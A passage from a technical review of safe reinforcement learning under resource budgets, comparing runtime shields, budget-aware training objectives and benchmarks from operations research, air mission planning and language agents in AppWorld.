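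The latent Q-barrier adds a budget check to this kind of agent. "Latent" refers to the compressed description of the state and history that the network learns. For each action, the shield calculates the margin

$$b = B - \hat{Q}_C(s,a),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $\hat{Q}_C$ is the highest of four predictions of future cost. If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's probability by $e^{b}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For continuous actions, it draws eight candidates from the policy and weights them by the same factor.

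Suppose the rover has 1 unit of charge left for its last stage and its policy would drive fast 90% of the time. Driving fast is predicted to use 2 units, so the margin is −1 and the shield lowers the probability to about 77%. The strength of the correction also depends on the unit of measurement. If an engineer counted charge in tenths of a unit, the margin would be −10 and the rover would almost never drive fast.

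*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* describes the margin as "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate". A stricter version blocks every action with a negative margin, or takes the action with the lowest predicted cost if every margin is negative. The two versions performed similarly in most environments. The paper also proves that the overspend in a run is at most the sum, over all steps, of the cost critic's errors, the errors in predicting the next state, and the extra predicted cost of not choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost. This bound applies only if the first step has a non-negative state margin, and a total of 0.1 per step would still permit an overspend of 10 over 100 steps.

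The experiments compared the shielded agent with SCARED, the in-context method that supplied its underlying policy, on five kinds of task. Three had goals and obstacles in new places, and the agent could not sense them from a distance. The other two had new target speeds. In SafeDarkRoom, one of the navigation tasks, the shield raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On Ant, a simulated walker, the reward rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34.

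The shielded agent at first had higher costs than SCARED on the Point and Car navigation tasks. Its costs became lower only from the third run on Point and the second on Car, which is a drawback if the first run in a new place has to be safe. Average costs were within the limit at most of the budget levels tested, but exceeded it when the budget was close to zero.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the shield cut the cost by 81% but also cut the reward by 39%. This task had the largest errors in predicting the next state, which may have made the cost estimates too high.

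### Setting a new limit at every step

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) works with any trained policy and does not predict future cost. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget $R_t$ by the number of remaining steps:

$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T - t}\; g_t.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run, and $g_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that tightens the limit when conditions look risky, such as in dense or rapidly changing traffic. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If the proposed action's cost would exceed $\tau_t$, the shield replaces the action with a safer fallback.

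A shield can enforce a hard budget if it knows each action's cost in advance and always has a fallback within the step's limit. No step can then use more than the remaining budget, so total use cannot exceed the original budget. Tomashevskiy's theorem assumes that the step limits add up to no more than the budget, but this may fail because the limits rise when the agent uses less than its share.

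When costs are random, a shield can check either the worst-case cost or the average cost. Suppose the rover has a hard budget of 4 units and $g_t = 1$. The first-stage limit is 2, so a shield that checks the worst case blocks driving fast, which might use 3. The rover drives slowly, has 3 units left and can then drive fast. It earns 4, one less than the best policy. A shield that checks average costs would allow more, but the rover could exceed its budget. With a hard budget of 3 units, for example, the rover would drive slowly first and have 2 left. The shield would then allow it to drive fast, which uses 2 units on average but 3 half the time, one more than the rover has left.

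Dividing the budget equally also works poorly for costs that are either 0 or 1. If an agent is allowed 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000, its limit for the first step is 0.025. The shield therefore blocks every unsafe step until only 25 steps are left, and then allows all 25 to be unsafe. The shield also does not reserve any budget for unavoidable later costs. If the rover's second stage were a steep hill that used at least 3 units, the shield would still let it use 2 of its 4 units in the first stage, leaving too few for the hill.

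Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on four simulated driving tasks, with traffic conditions that ranged from stable to highly variable. CPSS reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy compared it only with the same policy without a shield, so the results do not show whether changing the limit works better than keeping it fixed. They also do not show whether the agent kept to its budget, which applied to a measure of how close the car came to danger rather than to collisions.

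The shield helped much less in one of the hardest settings, merging into highly variable traffic, where the car collided in 2.5% of runs without it and 2.0% with it. The detailed tables may also contain errors. For the shielded car in this setting, they list a collision rate of 0.0198, a proximity risk of 0.0198 and a minimum distance of 19.80, all with the same standard deviation of 0.007.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

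| Method | Filter at run time? | What the agent needs at run time | Effect of underestimating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | No | Remaining budget and number of steps | The policy learns that unaffordable actions are safe |
| SEVPO | No | Only the trained policy | The policy pursues reward in unsafe states |
| Latent Q-barrier | Yes | Remaining budget, recent history and cost critics | The shield leaves high-cost actions too likely |
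| CPSS | Yes | Remaining budget, number of steps, cost of the next action and a fallback | The shield approves actions that exceed the step limit |

Tracking actual spending can limit how far the agent goes over budget, but only if the agent knows which action uses less. Suppose the rover has 150 units for a trip of 100 stages, and every cost estimate is wrongly set to 1 unit per stage for both fast and slow driving. Under BCRL's soft update, the rover always appears to have 50 units to spare, so it can drive fast throughout and use 200 units on average.

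The latent Q-barrier subtracts actual costs from the budget, so its margins eventually become negative. But it predicts the same cost for both speeds, so it reduces their probabilities equally and their relative likelihood stays the same. The underlying policy might still slow down if it had learned to respond to a shrinking budget.

CPSS can recover if its fallback is a fixed instruction to drive slowly. It lets the rover drive fast until about halfway through the trip, when the limit falls below 1 unit per stage. The rover then drives slowly and finishes only 2 units over budget. If CPSS picked the fallback with the lowest predicted cost, it would not favor driving slowly.

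Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect of a poor cost estimate by stopping the training of BCRL's cost critic early. They describe the effect as minor, and the average cost stayed within the limit on three of six tasks. But on the two CarCircle tasks, it rose from about half the limit to 2.79 and 2.49 times the limit when the critic had only 20% of its training. On CarCircle2, the cost was even higher with half the training, at 3.36 times the limit.

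## How well do these methods work on resource problems?

Most benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning count collisions, boundary crossings or excess speed. An agent can often avoid these events altogether by moving more carefully. A delivery robot can't avoid using its battery, and a factory can't avoid using raw materials, so an agent with a resource limit has to decide which uses are worth it. A few recent studies test agents on such limits, or on operating rules such as storage capacities. The results are mixed, and how safe an agent looks depends a lot on how the researchers count violations.

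### Factories, supply chains and power grids

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine simulated planning problems from operations research. In one, the agent orders stock for a supply chain over 30 days. In another, it runs three compressors at a gas plant and has to service each one before it is likely to fail. The reward is profit, or the negative of running costs. A separate cost adds up broken rules, such as overfull storage or late maintenance.

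Eight algorithms were tested with a limit of 25 on this cost, averaged over 10 test runs. The main comparison covers eight problems, including a version of the maintenance problem with random breakdowns.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | Problems where it met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Lagrange multiplier, with small policy updates | 5 of 8 |
| CPO | Checks the estimated cost of each update | 4 of 8 |
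| FOCOPS | Simpler relative of CPO | 3 of 8 |
| OnCRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 of 8 |
| P3O | Penalty for exceeding the limit | 3 of 8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Lagrange multiplier, with reused experience | 2 of 8 |
| SAC with PID | PID-controlled multiplier, with reused experience | 1 of 8 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | Lagrange multiplier, with reused experience | 1 of 8 |

Most of these problems have no randomness, so a commercial solver can compute the best plan that obeys every rule. Ramanujam and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one algorithm came within 35% of the solver's reward with a cost below 25. By this lenient standard, the algorithms solved five of the eight problems. They failed at blending raw materials and at two versions of production scheduling.

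Production scheduling is hard to learn partly because a small change can have an abrupt effect. A task cannot run below its minimum batch size, so a slight shortage of one material cancels the whole batch. The agent may see the consequences only several steps later, when the product is missing.

The limit of 25 also does not represent a resource budget well. In production scheduling, the cost adds the number of broken storage limits to the amount by which the simulator corrected impossible batch sizes, so the total has no natural unit. The simulator also removes stock that exceeds storage capacity. A policy with a cost of 20 meets the limit, but a real plant might be unable to carry out the policy's plan.

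The cost at the end of training also did not reliably predict the cost in tests. Ramanujam and colleagues called a gap between the two significant if it was over both 100 (four times the limit) and 30%. At least one algorithm had a gap this large in six of the eight problems.

### Supplying several regions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, studied rules that apply only in some situations. In one scenario, a simulated drone sprays pesticide at a constant rate, so the time it spends over a region determines how much that region receives. One rule requires region 3 to receive at least 800 units if region 2 receives more than 300. The reward favours flying faster, which uses less pesticide. A second scenario involves distributing medical supplies in Beijing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

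The drone can satisfy the rule by giving region 2 no more than 300 units or by giving region 3 at least 800. The proposed algorithm, SCRL, learns a separate penalty for each option, much like a Lagrange multiplier. It then picks at random which penalty to apply, with probabilities

$$p_1 = \frac{1/\kappa_1}{1/\kappa_1 + 1/\kappa_2}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1,$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the two penalties. If they are 1 and 3, SCRL applies the smaller one 75% of the time. Always pursuing the option that looks closer to being met could trap the agent if that option is impossible. A version that did this had average violations of 0.7 and 0.3 units in the two scenarios, compared with zero for SCRL.

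The table gives the average violation over 10 runs, with reward in brackets. The "fallback" tasks require equal shares if the agent cannot meet certain minimum supplies. The "joint" tasks require both equal shares and minimum supplies, which may be impossible to achieve together. DDPG does not account for the rules. CAL is Wu and colleagues' 2024 method, which uses conservative cost critics.

| Task | DDPG | CAL | SCRL |
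|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, if-then rule | 4.8 (−2.1) | 16.8 (−4.1) | 0.0 (−13.1) |
| Medical, fallback | 30.2 (−2.7) | 13.3 (−4.7) | 0.0 (−18.5) |
| Medical, joint | 54.0 (−2.1) | 36.2 (−5.0) | 37.2 (−9.6) |
| Pesticide, if-then rule | 4.9 (−2.1) | 6.7 (−3.8) | 0.01 (−45.4) |
| Pesticide, fallback | 10.4 (−2.1) | 7.6 (−3.7) | 0.0 (−9.5) |
| Pesticide, joint | 19.5 (−2.1) | 18.6 (−2.4) | 4.3 (−24.5) |

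SCRL followed the rules almost perfectly on the four tasks without conflicting requirements. But the comparison puts CAL at a disadvantage, because CAL cannot represent these rules directly and was given a substitute cost. An earlier method that enforced only half of each rule also had zero violations on two tasks. On the medical if-then task, it scored −14.7, close to SCRL's −13.1.

These rules set minimum supplies and fair shares, and only the reward discourages using too much overall. The rules apply to average supplies, which can defeat the purpose of an if-then rule. Suppose the drone delivers 600 units to region 2 in half its runs and none in the others. The average is 300, so the rule never takes effect, and region 3 may receive nothing even when region 2 receives 600. Zhang and colleagues do not report violations during training, and argue that safe exploration is unnecessary with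 a reliable simulator.

### An average that hides one bad scenario

Averaging over different situations can be just as misleading. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air strikes in a commercial war-game simulator. For each mission, the agent chooses a complete plan or stands down. A violation occurs if a crewed aircraft is lost, returns with less than 15% of its fuel or enters closed airspace. At most 5% of missions may have a violation.

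This limit can apply to the average over all scenarios or to each scenario separately. If two scenarios are equally common, and an agent never breaks a rule in one but breaks a rule in 10% of missions in the other, its average is 5%. The agent would meet a 5% limit on the average but not a 5% limit on each scenario.

Bagci and colleagues trained seven algorithms three times each, with 8,000 missions per run, and tested every agent on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios. One CPO agent had violations in 3.4% of its test missions overall, but in 17% in one scenario. A PPO-Lagrangian agent whose strike routes had to avoid closed airspace had violations in 3.9% overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario.

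Their own algorithm, HardNet-PPO, uses a learned risk function. Five classifiers each predict the probability that a plan will cause a violation, and the agent may normally choose the plan only if all five predictions are at most 5%. During training, it may try other plans in a scenario as long as violations there stay below about 5% of missions so far. The algorithm uses the last 2,000 training missions to adjust the threshold.

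The table gives the share of test missions with a violation, first when the agent always used its most probable plan and then when it drew plans at random from its policy. A "case" is one trained agent in one scenario.

| Algorithm | Most probable plan | Randomly drawn plan | Cases within 5% (most probable / random) | Reward with most probable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 44.2% | 42.9% | 4 / 2 of 15 | 0.686 |
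| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.4% | 5.8% | 15 / 10 of 15 | 0.581 |
| CPO | 1.7% | 5.1% | 13 / 10 of 15 | 0.497 |
| FOCOPS | 0.4% | 2.9% | 15 / 14 of 15 | 0.500 |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15 / 15 of 15 | 0.574 |

PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS were as safe as HardNet-PPO when they used their most probable plan. HardNet-PPO was safer when plans were drawn at random and during training, where about 4% of its missions had a violation, compared with about 7% to 18% for the four algorithms that limited the average.

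An agent can also avoid every violation by standing down, which earns 0.34. In two of the five scenarios, HardNet-PPO usually failed to press its attack, although unconstrained PPO had found a safe and effective plan in three of six attempts. In one of these scenarios, two HardNet-PPO agents pressed the attack in 58 and 64 of their 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 and 54 of those, respectively, ended in a violation. Each violation blocked further exploration for about 20 missions. This restriction made training safer but also made it harder to find a safe plan, because showing with 95% confidence that a plan's risk is at most 5% takes at least 59 trials without a violation ($0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$).

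The study provides limited evidence about resource budgets. The agents broke the fuel rule in only 10 of 42,000 test missions. They also made just one decision per mission, so they never had to ration fuel from step to step.

### Language agents with a limited number of steps

Language agents face a problem much closer to the rover's. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing short programs. The budget limits the agent's steps, its calls to the apps, or the tokens (short pieces of text) it generates. After every step, the agent reads how much of its budget remains, which is a form of state augmentation that uses text.

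The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, with a separate policy trained for each resource. Agents were also trained on BabyAI, a text-based gridworld with a limited number of turns. Before training, the models did poorly even though they could read their budgets. With 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only task success helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets.

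The other ten training objectives take the budget into account. For each one, the table shows how far its rate of tasks completed within budget falls below that of the best of the ten, averaged across all the tested budgets, resources and models.

| Objective | Effect of the budget on the reward | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | A learned charge for overspending, plus a charge for its size | 2.9 |
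| Gate | Zero for any run over budget | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | A charge that grows from the first action | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | A smooth charge that starts at the budget | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | A smooth charge that also applies within budget | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | Success is worth less the more the run overspends | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 for any run over budget | 6.0 |
| Rate | A learned charge for overspending, whatever its size | 7.5 |
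| Trunc | The run stops at the budget | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | A charge proportional to the overspend, up to a maximum | 14.0 |

Dual is the closest to a CMDP method. If a run uses $C$ units of a budget $B$, its reward is

$$R - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ \tfrac{C}{B} - 1\big)\Big) - \Lambda_B\,\mathbf{1}[C > B],$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The price $\Lambda_B$ is a scaled Lagrange multiplier that rises when more than 5% of runs with budget $B$ overspend. If the agent succeeds in 30 steps on a budget of 20 and the price is 0.2, its reward is $1 - 0.25 - 0.2 = 0.55$. Each budget has its own price, so the agent cannot make up for overspending on tight budgets by saving on generous ones.

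The penalty for the size of the overrun matters because training compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. If all eight exceed the budget, the learned penalty is the same for each and does not affect the comparison, but the penalty for size still favours attempts with smaller overruns.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual combined more app calls into each step when steps were scarce. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per step, although its instructions also recommended combining calls. The improvements carried over to budgets not used in training and, for step limits, to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. However, when the budget limited app calls instead of steps, the number of calls depended mostly on task difficulty and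 changed little with the budget.

### Learned restraint and external cut-offs

A program can enforce a step limit by stopping the agent when its steps run out, but this does not teach the agent to finish in time. In AppWorld, marking a task as complete counts as a step, so an agent that uses its last step for something else fails the task.

Trunc and Gate test whether a cut-off during training is enough. Both give a reward of 1 for success within budget and zero otherwise. Trunc stops the run at the budget, while Gate lets it continue. Gate's average gap to the best objective was less than half as large as Trunc's. Lamb and colleagues explain that under Gate, the agent also learns from what it does after the budget runs out. If another attempt at the same task succeeds within budget, training makes the actions in the attempt that exceeded it less likely. Trunc is faster, however, because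 it generates no steps beyond the budget.

Every run under Trunc complies during training, so this doesn't show that the agent has learned to stay within budget. To test this, Lamb and colleagues ran agents without a cut-off and counted how often they finished within budget. Gate-Neg generally did best on this measure, but it completed fewer tasks within budget than Gate, perhaps because the penalty made the agent hesitant near the limit. No objective produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cut-off.

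The best approach for a strict budget therefore seems to be letting the agent exceed it during training, with a penalty, and adding a cut-off when the agent is in use. The training makes the agent more likely to finish within the budget, and the cut-off enforces the limit if it does not.

A cut-off suits tasks that can stop safely. A rover that stops halfway up a hill is stranded, so it needs a reserve or a backup policy. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses a milder cut-off for an agent that answers questions with a limited number of web searches. When the agent reaches the limit, it can no longer search, but it can still reason about what it has found and give an answer.

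### What violation counts can miss

| Study | What the limit covers | Violations during training | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujam and colleagues | Average total cost of broken rules | Reported as an average | 10 test runs per algorithm and problem |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average supply to each region | Not reported | 10 runs per method and task |
| Bagci and colleagues | Share of missions with a violation, overall or in each scenario | Counted for every mission | 3 trained agents per algorithm, 200 missions per scenario |
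| Lamb and colleagues | Overspending in each run | Used to set prices, but the main results are from tests | Mostly 1 trained agent per setting, 672 runs per AppWorld budget |

Only the air mission and language-agent studies show how often individual runs break the limit. Average costs can hide frequent violations. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, for example, found that a simulated car with an acceptable average cost exceeded its budget in 36% of runs. This matters less for the SafeOR-Gym problems without randomness, where repeated test runs gave similar costs, but a real factory faces uncertain demand and breakdowns.

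Small tests also cannot rule out frequent violations. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 5% takes 59 runs without a violation. Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 such runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to that trained agent under the test conditions.

Retraining the same algorithm can produce a noticeably different agent. When Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag three times, its rate of success within budget varied by about 10 percentage points at medium budgets. The 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate is therefore too small to show that Dual is better. Bagci and colleagues likewise decline to rank their three best constrained algorithms, whose rewards differed by at most 0.011, while the range between training runs was 0.06 to 0.08.

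The baselines may also perform better with more training or tuning. Bagci and colleagues kept the published settings of existing algorithms but allowed only 40 policy updates, compared with 500 in the CSPO experiments. Half of the training runs that limited the average had not reached their limit by the end. Ramanujam and colleagues note that CPO needs careful tuning. All four studies used simulators, so none shows how an agent would manage a physical resource.

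### Which risk and split-Q methods have faced resource limits?

Few of the methods that learn risk or split their Q-values have been clearly tested on a resource budget. HardNet-PPO's fuel limit was rarely a problem, and CAL had to use a substitute cost. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learned the probability of breaking a tank's storage limits, which is a similar problem, but their tests were small. ProbShield kept to a limit on fast downloads, but it calculated the risk from known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on speed limits, boundaries and hazards. The barrier method was tested on collisions, and SafeDSR's budget covered steps in hazardous areas.

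SAC-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian learn separate Q-values for reward and cost. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on only two of the eight SafeOR-Gym problems, and DDPG-Lagrangian on only one. This is weak evidence against splitting the estimates, because TRPO-Lagrangian also estimates reward and cost separately and did best. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the first two methods struggle because they reuse old experience, which may not match what the current policy does.

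The language-agent study has the clearest resource budget of the four, but its agents learn by comparing the total rewards of several attempts, without a risk function or split Q-values. Its results support showing an agent its remaining budget and penalising it for overspending, but they do not show whether a separate estimate of risk would help.
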